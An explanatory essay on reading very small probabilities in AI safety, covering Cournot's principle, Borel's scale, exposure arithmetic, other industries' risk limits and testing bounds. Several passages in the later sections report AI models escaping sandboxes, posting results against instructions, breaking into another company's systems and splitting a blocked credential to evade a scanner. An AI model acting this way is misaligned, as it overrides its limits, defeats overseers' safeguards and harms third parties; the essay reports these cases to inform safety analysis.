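# How to interpret very small probabilities when the safety of an AI depends on them

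## What a very small probability means

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is. Very small probabilities matter in AI safety because nobody can prove that a complex artificial intelligence (AI) system will never do serious harm, so arguments for its safety tend to conclude only that such harm is extremely unlikely. Some researchers have also proposed designs in which an AI behaves safely because of an event that almost never happens, such as the arrival of a random signal.

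In February 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic published a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. It rated what it calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, as "very low but not negligible". METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall verdict, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. By August Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk, the risk from models that act against their developers' intentions, to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

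Phrases like these don't specify a number. "Very low" could describe a probability of one in a million (10^-6) or one of 10^-1000, which is a decimal point followed by 999 zeros and a 1, although few people would add "not negligible" to the second. In ordinary speech, people would describe both as "this will almost certainly not happen". Whether anyone should act differently on hearing the second number rather than the first depends partly on what kind of probability it is.

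### Frequency, chance and credence

Philosophers disagree about what a probability is. *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (Shafer, 2010) mentions an introduction to the subject that lists five competing interpretations. Three of them matter for very small probabilities.

On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the share of trials in which an event happens. If a developer records a million conversations with a chatbot and one goes badly wrong, the frequency of failure is 10^-6. The smallest nonzero frequency in n trials is 1/n, so observing a frequency of 10^-1000 would take at least 10^1000 trials, which no one will ever run. One could instead define the probability as the frequency in an endless series of trials, but that figure would come from a theory of the series rather than a count.

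A physical chance, which philosophers also call a propensity, belongs to a physical set-up. For example, a fair coin has a chance of one half of landing heads. The chances of independent events multiply, so even a simple set-up can produce arbitrarily small chances. If someone tosses 3,322 fair coins, the chance that all of them land heads is about 10^-1000. We can know this without observing the event, but the figure's accuracy depends on the physical assumptions that every coin is fair and that no toss influences another.

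A credence is the probability that a person or an AI assigns to a claim, all things considered. It is traditionally measured by the price someone would pay for a bet. Someone with a credence of 10^-6 in a claim would pay up to a dollar for a ticket worth a million dollars if the claim is true, and people can picture that bet. For someone with a credence of 10^-1000, a ticket worth even one cent would need a prize of 10^998 dollars. No betting behaviour could distinguish that person from someone whose credence was 10^-900. A credence this small has to come from a calculation, and its holder must be just as certain that the calculation is right, even though the argument behind it can contain errors.

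A stated probability is the number that a test, calculation or argument gives for an outcome, before we allow for a mistake in that test, calculation or argument. The 10^-1000 for the coins is a stated probability. Anthropic's "very low" seems closer to a credence, because its staff weighed the model's capabilities and behaviour together with the company's safeguards.

### Bits of improbability, and the gap between tiny and zero

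Probabilities this small are easier to compare as coin tosses than as powers of ten. An event with probability p has log2(1/p) bits of improbability, which is the number of fair coins that would all have to land heads to match it. A probability of 10^-6 is 19.9 bits, or about 20 tosses, and 10^-1000 is 3,321.9 bits, or about 3,322 tosses. A crowd could produce 20 heads in a row in an afternoon, but nobody has ever seen 3,322 in a row or expects to. Multiplying probabilities adds their bits, so an event of probability 10^-1000 is about as improbable as 167 independent one-in-a-million events all happening.

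Computers also handle 10^-6 and 10^-1000 differently. Most scientific software stores numbers in the 64-bit double-precision format, in which the smallest positive value is about 4.9 × 10^-324. This format can represent a number close to 10^-6, but a program that reads in 10^-1000 rounds it to exactly zero, which programmers call underflow. Repeated multiplication can also cause underflow. If a program starts with 1 and keeps multiplying by 0.1, the 324th multiplication gives 0. Programs can avoid this by storing the logarithm of a probability and adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The natural logarithm of 10^-1000 is about −2,302.6, which any calculator can hold.

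Rounding becomes a problem much sooner for probabilities close to 1 than for those close to 0. Double precision rounds a number to 1 if it is below 1 by less than about 5.5 × 10^-17. If an engineer records the probability that a system works, rather than the probability that it fails, a reliability of 1 − 10^-17 is stored as exactly 1. A spreadsheet can lose a risk of 10^-17 this way, even though it could have stored 10^-17 itself.

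If a very small probability is rounded to zero, no later evidence can raise it. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Enough evidence can raise a tiny probability to a substantial one, and that evidence may be surprisingly easy to get.

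Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 3,322 times and writes down the sequence of heads and tails. Before the tosses, the probability of that exact sequence was about 10^-1000. Suppose also that the writer garbles one record in a thousand, with every garbled sequence equally likely. Garbling would also have had only about a 10^-1000 chance of producing this particular sequence, so the two tiny factors cancel, and someone who reads the record ends with odds of about 999 to 1 that it is right. Reading a page of text is enough to raise the reader's probability for that sequence from 10^-1000 to near certainty. A reader who started at exactly zero would have to keep rejecting the record however many witnesses confirmed it. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, recalls that the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet puzzled over a closely related case, in which an imperfect witness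 reports the numbers drawn in a lottery.

Even an event with a probability of exactly zero can sometimes happen. When a quantity can take any value on a continuous scale, standard probability theory assigns each value a probability of zero, yet one of them occurs.

### Cournot's principle

Going from "the probability is tiny" to "it will not happen" requires a principle from outside mathematics. The usual one is Cournot's principle, under which an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen on a given trial. It is named after Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist, but the idea is older. Shafer (2006), in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*, traces it to Jacob Bernoulli, whose 1713 book contains a proof that in a long enough series of independent trials, the frequency of an event will very probably be close to its probability. Bernoulli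 treated "very probably" as certain for practical purposes, which let him use frequencies to estimate probabilities.

In 1843 Cournot applied the idea to physical events. A heavy cone can in principle balance on its tip, but the probability is so small that he called the event physically impossible. He also made the much bolder claim that the mathematics of probability has empirical content only because we rule out such events. Many leading probabilists of the early twentieth century agreed, including Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms are still standard. According to Shafer (2008), in *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, Kolmogorov wrote that one can be practically certain that an event of very small probability will not happen on a single trial.

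The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet distinguished two forms of the principle. The strong form, given above, is that a particular event of very small probability will not happen on a particular trial. The weak form is more cautious and holds only that such events happen very rarely over many trials. If a system has a 10^-6 probability of failure on each run, we can predict under the strong form that the next run will be safe, and under the weak form that failures will be very rare over a long series of runs. Kolmogorov, Paul Lévy and Émile Borel held the strong form, while Fréchet preferred the weak one.

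Shafer points out a gap in the weak form, even though it sounds safer. It implies only that observed frequencies are usually close to probabilities. Anyone who estimates a probability from an actual set of trials is assuming that what usually happens has happened this time, which is the strong form again. Kolmogorov thought this assumption reasonable only when there is some reason to believe that the case at hand has no special features that set it apart from the others. A trial that somebody picked because the system looks likely to fail on it has such a feature. A statement about many trials is also little comfort when a catastrophe could happen only once, so people want the strong form there.

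Some contemporaries thought the strong form made no sense. The biologist Félix Le Dantec wrote in 1907 that the probability of an isolated throw is meaningless, and that only long-run regularities deserve study. *Borel et la martingale de Saint-Pétersbourg* (Bru, Bru and Chung, 1999) describes the quarrel that followed. For Borel, the whole aim of the theory was to foresee some events with a certainty that is "humanly absolute", including single events if their probability is extreme enough. On Le Dantec's view, a safety engineer could not give a meaningful probability that the first launch of a new system will fail.

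### Why the event must be named in advance

The principle depends on the words "singled out in advance", and the string of 3,322 tosses shows why. There are 2^3,322 possible strings, each with the same probability of about 10^-1000, and one of them must come up. Anyone who tosses a coin 3,322 times therefore produces an event of about that probability, but nobody can write a string down first and then toss it.

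The principle doesn't strictly require the event to be specified in advance. If all 3,322 tosses came up heads, observers would suspect a trick coin even if no one had mentioned heads beforehand. Shafer therefore asks only that the event be salient for some reason. It may be very simple, highly probable under a plausible rival hypothesis, or specified in advance. There may be many salient events, but the chance that at least one of them occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. If a million events each have probability 10^-6, there can be a sizeable chance that at least one occurs, but if each has probability 10^-1000, that chance is at most 10^-994. The number of things an observer might have found remarkable afterwards therefore matters a good deal at 10^-6, but at 10^-1000 it matters only for lists on the scale of all possible strings.

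The requirement that an event be named in advance also limits what an AI safety argument can show. According to METR, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers eight specific pathways to sabotage. These were named in advance, so if the stated probability of one of them is very small, Cournot's principle lets us predict that it will not happen, but the principle supports no prediction about a pathway that no one thought of.

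In *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, Galvan (2024) defines an event as practically certain if it is selected before a long sequence of trials and its relative frequency in those trials is very close to 1. Two events that exclude each other cannot both qualify, because their frequencies cannot both be close to 1. From this Galvan proves that at most one probability distribution can correctly describe a given experiment. However, the definition does not distinguish degrees of practical certainty, so "the system does not fail" would qualify whether the probability of failure was 10^-6 or 10^-1000.

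A second way to guard against choosing the event after seeing the result is to replace the event with a bet, which a gambler has to place beforehand. In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville showed that Cournot's principle is equivalent to the principle that a gambler who bets at the odds set by the probabilities, and never risks more than the initial stake, will not multiply that stake by a large factor. The chance of multiplying it by 1/p or more is at most p. Calling a failure a one-in-a-million event amounts to saying that no one will turn one dollar into a million by betting on it. For a probability of 10^-1000, the gambler would have to double the money about 3,322 times in a row, one doubling for each bit of improbability.

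### Borel's scale of negligible probabilities

None of this settles how small a probability must be before it can be ignored in practice. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon used 1 in 10,000 as his cut-off for practical decisions. Borel, a founder of modern measure theory, proposed a stricter scale with several levels, which Shafer cites from Borel's 1939 book. *Sur les probabilités universellement négligeables* (1930), a separate note in the proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences, contains Borel's most extreme threshold, and he reprinted it in the same book.

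| Borel's level | Negligible probability | Bits of improbability |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10^-6 | 19.9 |
| Terrestrial | 10^-15 | 49.8 |
| Cosmic | 10^-50 | 166.1 |
| Universal (1930 note) | below 10^-1000 | more than 3,321.9 |

The levels reflect different points of view. A person who worried about every one-in-a-million accident would never leave the house, but if a billion people each face a risk of 10^-6, about a thousand of them will have the accident. The terrestrial level is a billion times lower than the human level, so at that level the chance that any of a billion people has the accident is about 10^-6.

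On Borel's scale, Anthropic's phrase "not negligible" could cover very different risks. By the human standard, it means a risk above 10^-6. But a catastrophe would affect everybody, and by the terrestrial standard any risk above 10^-15 would qualify, which extends the range by nine powers of ten. A risk of 10^-1000 would be negligible on any reading of Borel.

In his 1930 note, Borel looked for the point at which a probability becomes negligible over the widest stretch of time and space that people can conceive. He concluded that any probability below 10^-1000 should count as rigorously equal to zero in every question about our universe. He wrote that the fact that it is not truly zero might interest a metaphysician, but that for the scientist the corresponding phenomena are absolutely impossible.

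This cannot be literally true. Each possible record of 4,000 coin tosses has a probability of about 10^-1204, which is below Borel's limit. If all these probabilities were zero, they would add up to zero, but one of the records is certain to appear. The note is very hard to fault as a rule about events named beforehand, within a probability model of a particular physical system. If the model is sound, a scientist can safely predict that a named event of probability 10^-1000 will not happen.

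### Small is not impossible

Critics say that even the careful version confuses rarity with impossibility. In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn called it a common mistake to suppose that very unlikely things do not happen. More recently, the statistician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, quoted by Shafer, called Cournot's principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". They wonder whether Borel, Lévy and Kolmogorov used it partly to dismiss the question of what probability means.

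They can appeal to the lottery paradox. In one old form of lottery, the organisers draw 5 numbers out of 90, which allows 43,949,268 combinations if order does not count. Each combination has a probability of about 2.3 × 10^-8, well under Borel's human threshold. Applying the principle to each combination implies that none of them will be drawn, which is absurd. Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, since a lottery with 10^1000 tickets would produce the same contradiction at a probability of 10^-1000.

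Shafer has defended the principle for two decades, though his defence has changed. In 2006 his main argument was about testing. To test a probabilistic theory, one picks an event to which the theory assigns a very small probability and rejects the theory if the event happens. Anyone who does this is using Cournot's principle, even if they don't call it that. If no observation, however improbable, could count against a theory, its probabilities would have no connection to the world.

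By 2024 Shafer spoke of prediction instead of certainty. In his account, every probability is a forecast, and a forecaster may treat a few of the extreme ones as predictions, provided that they are simple and made before the event. This resolves the lottery problem, because no one can make tens of millions of separate predictions, and there is no special reason to include "ticket 31,407,226 will lose" among the few. The French government reasoned similarly when it ran the five-number lottery and ignored the possibility that anyone would guess all five numbers.

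In a 2026 article in the magazine ERCIM News, Shafer concedes that events of small probability happen all the time, and bases the principle on experience. A person may predict that a forecaster who has withstood certain betting strategies in the past will withstand similar ones in future. The track record justifies this prediction only for the kinds of bet it includes. By this standard, a new AI model has little track record to justify confidence in it. METR reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4.6, saying that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

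Diaconis and Skyrms are right about the word "impossible", because a very small probability is still not zero and does not justify certainty. Shafer's argument from testing is also inconclusive, because a Bayesian can compare theories without ruling out any event. But when the numbers are extreme, Bayesian arithmetic leads to a conclusion close to Cournot's. Suppose that an engineer gives odds of a billion to one in favour of a model of some system over a rival in which failure is certain. If the failure then occurs, and the model gave it a probability of 10^-6, the engineer should still favour the model by a thousand to one. If the model gave it a probability of 10^-1000, the odds are now 10^991 to one against the model. Since a single failure would so thoroughly discredit the model, giving the failure a probability of 10^-1000 is in practice very close to saying that it will not happen.

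### "But there's still a chance, right?"

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a possibility remains open because its probability is not zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, describes a conversation with a man who did not believe in evolution. When Yudkowsky pointed to the DNA that humans and chimpanzees share, the man suggested that the similarity might be a coincidence. Yudkowsky replied that the odds against this were something like 2 to the power of 750,000,000 to one, and the man said, "But there's still a chance, right?"

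In the units used above, the coincidence has 750 million bits of improbability, while 10^-1000 has only about 3,300. Yudkowsky argues that people sort chances into "no chance" and "a tiny chance, but worth keeping track of", and that they put any number they can write down in the second group. 10^-1000 is as easy to write and to hold in mind as 10^-6. No feeling is faint enough to match a probability that small, so the reader reacts as if it were an ordinary small chance, like that of winning a lottery.

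Yudkowsky also sees a double standard in the man's reply. People accept that they must give up a belief if someone proves it false, but they feel free to keep it if the argument against it is merely overwhelming. He finds no principled cutoff, since someone who may ignore odds of a googol (10^100) to one because they fall short of proof may equally ignore a probability of 0.9. He admits that his own figure was overconfident as a credence, because people who quote such odds are wrong far more often than the odds imply. This is a reason to doubt the calculation, but it doesn't make the coincidence itself more likely.

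"The risk is not zero" is true of every AI system anyone could build, so it gives no reason to prefer one system to another or to delay a release. A useful objection to a safety claim has to include a way the outcome could happen and a probability for it that the objector is willing to defend. With the 3,322 coins, saying that they might all land heads is not useful, but saying that somebody may have swapped in two-headed coins is a reason to inspect them.

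## How small a failure probability needs to be

A failure probability is stated per unit of use, such as one request to a chatbot, one hour of flight or one year of a reactor's operation. To judge whether it is small enough, we also need to know the exposure, which is the number of units over which the failure could occur. A probability of 10^-6 per run would be reassuring for a machine that runs once, but alarming for one that runs a million times a day, because that machine would fail about once a day on average.

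### From one occasion to many

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of N occasions, independently of what happens on the others. The probability that it doesn't fail is 1 − p on one occasion and (1 − p)^N on all N, so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 1 − e^(−Np), which depends only on the product Np. If Np is far below 1, the chance is roughly Np itself. If Np equals 1, as with a million tries at a one-in-a-million event, the chance is about 63%, and at Np = 10 it is above 99.99%. The approximation also avoids a rounding error. With p = 10^-17 and N = 10^18, a failure is almost certain, but a program that computes 1 − (1 − p)^N can round 1 − p to 1 and return a chance of zero.

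Real occasions are rarely independent, and without independence the formula no longer holds. But the chance of at least one failure is still at most Np, an upper limit called the union bound. Adding up the N separate probabilities counts an outcome with one failure once and an outcome with two failures twice, so the sum can exceed the true chance but can't fall below it. Np is also exactly the expected number of failures, whether or not the occasions are independent. If the rate differs from one occasion to the next, the sum of the separate rates replaces Np.

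OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. If each makes ten requests a week, the exposure is 12 billion requests. The last column of this table treats the requests as independent.

| Failure rate per request | Expected failures a week | Chance of at least one in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 12,000 | practically 1 |
| 10^-9 | 12 | 99.9994% |
| 10^-12 | 0.012 | 1.2% |
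| 10^-15 | 0.000012 | 0.0012% |
| 10^-1000 | 1.2 × 10^-990 | 1.2 × 10^-990 |

An exposure of 12 billion requests uses up 33.5 bits of improbability, which is more than a rate of 10^-6 has but only about 1% of what a rate of 10^-1000 has. No physically possible exposure would use up the rest. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had made one request in every Planck time (about 5 × 10^-44 seconds) since the Big Bang, there would have been about 10^141 requests. At a rate of 10^-1000, the chance of even one failure among them would be about 10^-859.

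The same average can hide very different risks. Suppose the failures come from a bad software update that occurs in one week out of a million and makes every request that week fail. Each request still has a failure probability of 10^-6 and the average is still 12,000 failures a week, but almost every week has none, and about once in 19,000 years all 12 billion requests in a week fail. Safeguards that share a cause of failure can likewise fail together. If each failure is a spelling mistake, people might reasonably prefer the rare bad week. If each failure gives someone instructions that help them build a weapon, a society might withstand a scattered few, but 12 billion in a week could do irreparable damage.

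A failure rate also depends on who is making the requests. Engineers define it over an input distribution, which is a stated mix of situations, and an average over ordinary users may leave out the people most likely to cause failures. Suppose ordinary requests fail at a rate of 10^-9, but one request in a million comes from someone who is trying to cause a failure and succeeds one time in a hundred. Ordinary users then produce about 12 failures a week and attackers about 120.

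A request is often the wrong unit for measuring the failure rate of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent that takes 10,000 actions in a session, each with a 10^-6 chance of serious error, has about a 1% chance of making at least one such error. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that kept trying where earlier models had given up. In one test, it spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), found one, and posted its results to a public website against instructions. OpenAI writes that persistence gives such models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A failure rate per request would not reflect these extra opportunities, because the model made many attempts in response to a single request.

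### Working back from a tolerable total

A designer can also do this calculation in reverse, dividing the number of failures they would tolerate by the number of requests to get the highest acceptable failure probability per request. The 12 billion weekly requests in the example add up to about 6.2 × 10^11 a year.

| Tolerable total for the whole service | Highest acceptable rate per request |
|---|---|
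| One failure a week | 8 × 10^-11 |
| One failure a year | 1.6 × 10^-12 |
| A 1% chance of any failure in ten years | 1.6 × 10^-15 |
| A one-in-a-million chance of any failure in a year | 1.6 × 10^-18 |

The third row is close to Borel's terrestrial level of 10^-15, although he reached it by a rougher argument. The rates in the table are for failures that cause the harm in question. If only one bad answer in a thousand causes that harm, the acceptable rate of bad answers is a thousand times higher.

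Nobody who sets a requirement this way will arrive at 10^-1000. Even if a designer allowed only a 10^-50 chance, Borel's cosmic level, of one failure across the 10^141 imaginary requests above, the required failure rate would be 10^-191 per request. A sensible requirement for AI might fall anywhere between 10^-6 and 10^-20, depending on the harm and the number of users. A stated probability of 10^-1000 meets all these requirements by hundreds of powers of ten, so only its credibility remains in question.

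### What other industries demand

Aviation has the best-known numerical limits. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B* gives guidance on them, including a method for calculating a failure's average probability per flight hour. The limit falls as the consequences get worse. For a "major" failure, which reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, it is 10^-5 per flight hour. For a "hazardous" one it is 10^-7, and for a "catastrophic" one, which would usually destroy the aircraft, it is 10^-9.

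European regulators use the same figure for catastrophic failures and require them to be "extremely improbable". According to an extract from the European guidance reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2024), this means that nobody expects such a failure in the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of one type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a rate of 10^-9 per hour gives 0.06 expected failures, which fits that description.

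The figure of 10^-9 per flight hour comes from dividing a tolerable total among an aircraft's possible failures. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of them due to the aircraft's own systems, which gives a total of 10^-7 per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that a typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or 10^-9. By the union bound, if each of the 100 stays within its share, the probability that at least one occurs in a given hour can't exceed 10^-7, however the failures are related.

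European regulators also require designers to assume that any single component may fail during any flight, however improbable that is, and to ensure that its failure would not be catastrophic, according to another extract reproduced in Sassofia (2024). A manufacturer therefore can't justify a design in which one bolt's failure would be catastrophic by calculating that the bolt breaks once in 10^12 hours.

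In lecture notes for an MIT course, Kadak (2008) says American nuclear regulators aim to keep the frequency of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and is partly destroyed, below 10^-4 per reactor-year. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met this goal would have about one such accident a century. The goal can be this loose because the containment building around a damaged core can still protect the public. The usual American goal for a large early release of radioactive material is ten times stricter.

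These figures rest on a judgement about how much risk to people is acceptable. Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalised in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying from cancer, with a similar rule for fatal accidents. Kadak puts the American public's annual risk of death from cancer at about 2 in 1,000, so the permitted addition is about 2 × 10^-6 per person per year. That is a demanding limit for the few thousand people who live near a plant, but applied to each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion users, it would permit about 2,400 deaths a year.

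Structural engineers limit the probability of failure according to how many people a collapse would endanger and how much warning those people would get. The American standard ASCE/SEI 7-22 sets target annual probabilities of failure under ordinary loads, which exclude earthquakes. For an ordinary house or office, the target is 3 × 10^-5 for a failure that develops gradually and stays local, and 7 × 10^-7 for a sudden one that spreads through the structure. Hospitals and other essential buildings have stricter targets, and sheds have looser ones.

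The units make these numbers hard to compare at a glance, so this table converts them to one year of continuous operation.

| System and failure | Limit in its own unit | Per year of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, one catastrophic failure condition | 10^-9 per flight hour | 9 × 10^-6 |
| Aircraft, all systems together | 10^-7 per flight hour | 9 × 10^-4 |
| Reactor, core damage | 10^-4 per reactor-year | 10^-4 |
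| Ordinary building, sudden collapse that spreads | 7 × 10^-7 per year | 7 × 10^-7 |

Hour for hour, the building has to be safer than the aircraft, even though the aviation limit looks like the strictest. People spend much more of their lives in buildings, and they accept some extra risk to fly.

For the same reason, borrowing a number from aviation does not make an AI system as safe as an aircraft. If each request in the OpenAI example took one minute, the service would run for 200 million hours a week, and a limit of 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour would allow about ten a year. AI regulators could instead borrow the method of fixing a total and sharing it out.

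### What AI developers and governments state

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also begun to borrow the safety case from these industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power usually define "acceptably" with a number.

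OpenAI adopted the term "safety case" after a model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", but OpenAI attaches no failure rate to "sufficient". A detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports several numbers from the document, but they are response times rather than target probabilities. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. When a model in training reached the internet in September, monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job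 two and a half hours after they began investigating.

Response times matter for safety because halting quickly after a first failure reduces further exposure. But they don't measure how likely the first failure is, and a fast response doesn't help if that failure is the catastrophe.

OpenAI's other documents come closer to a numerical standard but don't state one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control over a model. It then checks whether the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", which it does not quantify. The tiers that guide this decision describe what a model can do, such as finding and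 exploiting unknown software flaws unaided. Similarly, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a highly capable model only once the risks are "sufficiently minimized".

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to precautions at each one, and be ready to pause if those precautions are not in place, but it leaves developers to choose the thresholds. Several laws use the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper says that he and his co-authors based their definition of a major AI-enabled terrorist attack partly on these laws. The figures specify how large a harm must be to count, but an engineer would also need to know how often society will tolerate a harm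 of that size.

According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally thinks it more than 10% likely that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. He shares the company's view that current models pose a low risk, but worries about future superintelligent systems. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year if it is spread evenly, a hundred times the American goal for damage to a reactor core. However, Hubinger's figure is his estimate of the risk, not a level he finds tolerable.

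OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* may explain why there are no targets. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability. The difficulty is real, since a target of 10^-12 per request would mean little if no one could check it, and checking it would take an enormous number of tests without a failure. But choosing a tolerable total requires no tests. It is a decision about how much harm to accept, and a developer can publish it, along with the exposure, before anyone knows how to measure the failure rate. Without such a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether two companies mean the same thing by "acceptable", or whether one company has quietly changed its mind. They can at least compare the companies' procedures.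 *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

An acceptable failure probability per request is easy to calculate from a limit on expected deaths. The US Bureau of Reclamation judges each of its dams against a threshold of one death per thousand years on average, so an accident that would kill 50 people may have a probability of up to 2 × 10^-5 a year. If a regulator treated OpenAI's whole service as one dam and applied this threshold to incidents with 50 deaths, dividing by 6.2 × 10^11 requests a year would give a limit of about 3 × 10^-17 per request. One can argue that a chatbot used by more than a billion people should be allowed more or less risk than a dam, but the calculation gives a specific limit to debate.

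### Harms that nobody has listed

A deeper objection is that there may be no total to set a limit on. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. Many of the possible harms of frontier AI have neither happened nor been imagined. In what the economist Frank Knight called "uncertainty", people know the possible events but not their probabilities. With frontier AI, even the list of events is incomplete. Probability theory starts from a described set of outcomes and adds up the probabilities of those that exclude one another. If nobody can describe the set, Carpenter and colleagues argue, probabilities lose much of their meaning.

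For example, OpenAI's staff tested a long-running model before using it internally, and it still failed in ways that none of the tests covered. In one case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later. An estimate that added up the failure rates from the existing tests would have left out this failure.

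Carpenter and colleagues think analysts should still use numbers, and they cite an American programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at a set hour and wind direction. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can estimate what it would lose. Carpenter and colleagues propose the same for AI: one group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, a separate group of underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each, and they repeat the process to cover more harms that nobody had imagined before. In the simplest version of their model, catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a random loss, so the expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss. They expect the method to restrain pessimists too, since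 a vague fear often looks less likely once someone has to spell out each step.

A regulator can set limits for named harms, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, without claiming to have listed every harm. It can also define a harm by its result and leave the cause open. "An incident in which an AI system contributes to more than 50 deaths" is a fairly clear event even if nobody can list the ways it might happen, and it has a probability in the sense that people could bet on it. This weakens the claim that no total exists. In practice, though, analysts can calculate only the part of the total that comes from causes they have thought of.

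The total risk is at least the probability of failure from unlisted causes and, by the union bound, at most that probability plus the sum of the named risks. If the unlisted causes have a combined probability of 10^-4 a year, a developer who reduces every named risk from 10^-6 to 10^-1000 has barely changed the total. Aviation regulators avoided this problem by taking their total from counted accidents, including those from causes nobody had foreseen, and then dividing it among the failures they could name. This is harder for frontier AI because the record is only a few years long and developers replace their models every few months.

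## How small a failure rate testing can show

The most direct way to find a system's failure rate is to run it many times and count the failures. If the system meets the stricter requirements above, the count will nearly always be zero. A count of zero rules out high failure rates but doesn't prove that the rate is zero, and more trials rule out lower rates.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would have made the result less than 5% likely, so the highest value they can't reject satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the highest value they can't reject is about 3/n.

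After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 99% upper bound is about 4.6/n. If one of the n trials ends in failure, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The 95% describes the testing procedure. If a system fails more often than 3/n, the developer has less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n trials and so reporting a bound that is too low. The developer's own confidence that the rate is below 3/n may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely would end up 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Someone who already had good reasons to expect a rate near 10^-9 would hardly change their mind after a thousand trials without a failure, and their confidence would rest on those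 reasons instead of the test.

The table's last column shows how long the OpenAI service in the earlier example, which handles 12 billion requests a week, would take to reach the required number of trials.

| Failure probability to show | Clean trials needed | Time at 12 billion a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 2.5 minutes |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 42 hours |
| 10^-12 | 3 × 10^12 | 4.8 years |
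| 10^-15 | 3 × 10^15 | 4,800 years |
| 10^-1000 | 3 × 10^1000 | 5 × 10^988 years |

Showing that a failure rate is half as large takes twice as many trials. Even if all 10^141 of the imaginary requests described earlier had gone well, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10^-141. No test can support a stated probability of 10^-1000.

A developer can count real use as a test, but then users suffer any failures. This method is also slow. A year without a failure shows only that the service averages fewer than about three failures a year. Showing that the chance of a failure in any one year is below one in a million would take three million years without a failure.

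### What a clean test leaves out

The bound holds only for the input distribution the developer sampled. In the earlier example with attackers, a tester who sampled only ordinary requests could correctly report a rate of 10^-9, but the average rate over all the service's traffic would be 11 times as high.

The trials must also be independent. If a developer generates three million test prompts from 1,000 templates, and the template decides whether the model fails, the test counts as only about 1,000 trials and the bound is 0.3% rather than 10^-6. The bound also depends on recognising failures when they happen. A checker that misses half of them at random doubles the number of trials needed, and if it never recognises a certain kind of failure, the test provides no bound on that kind.

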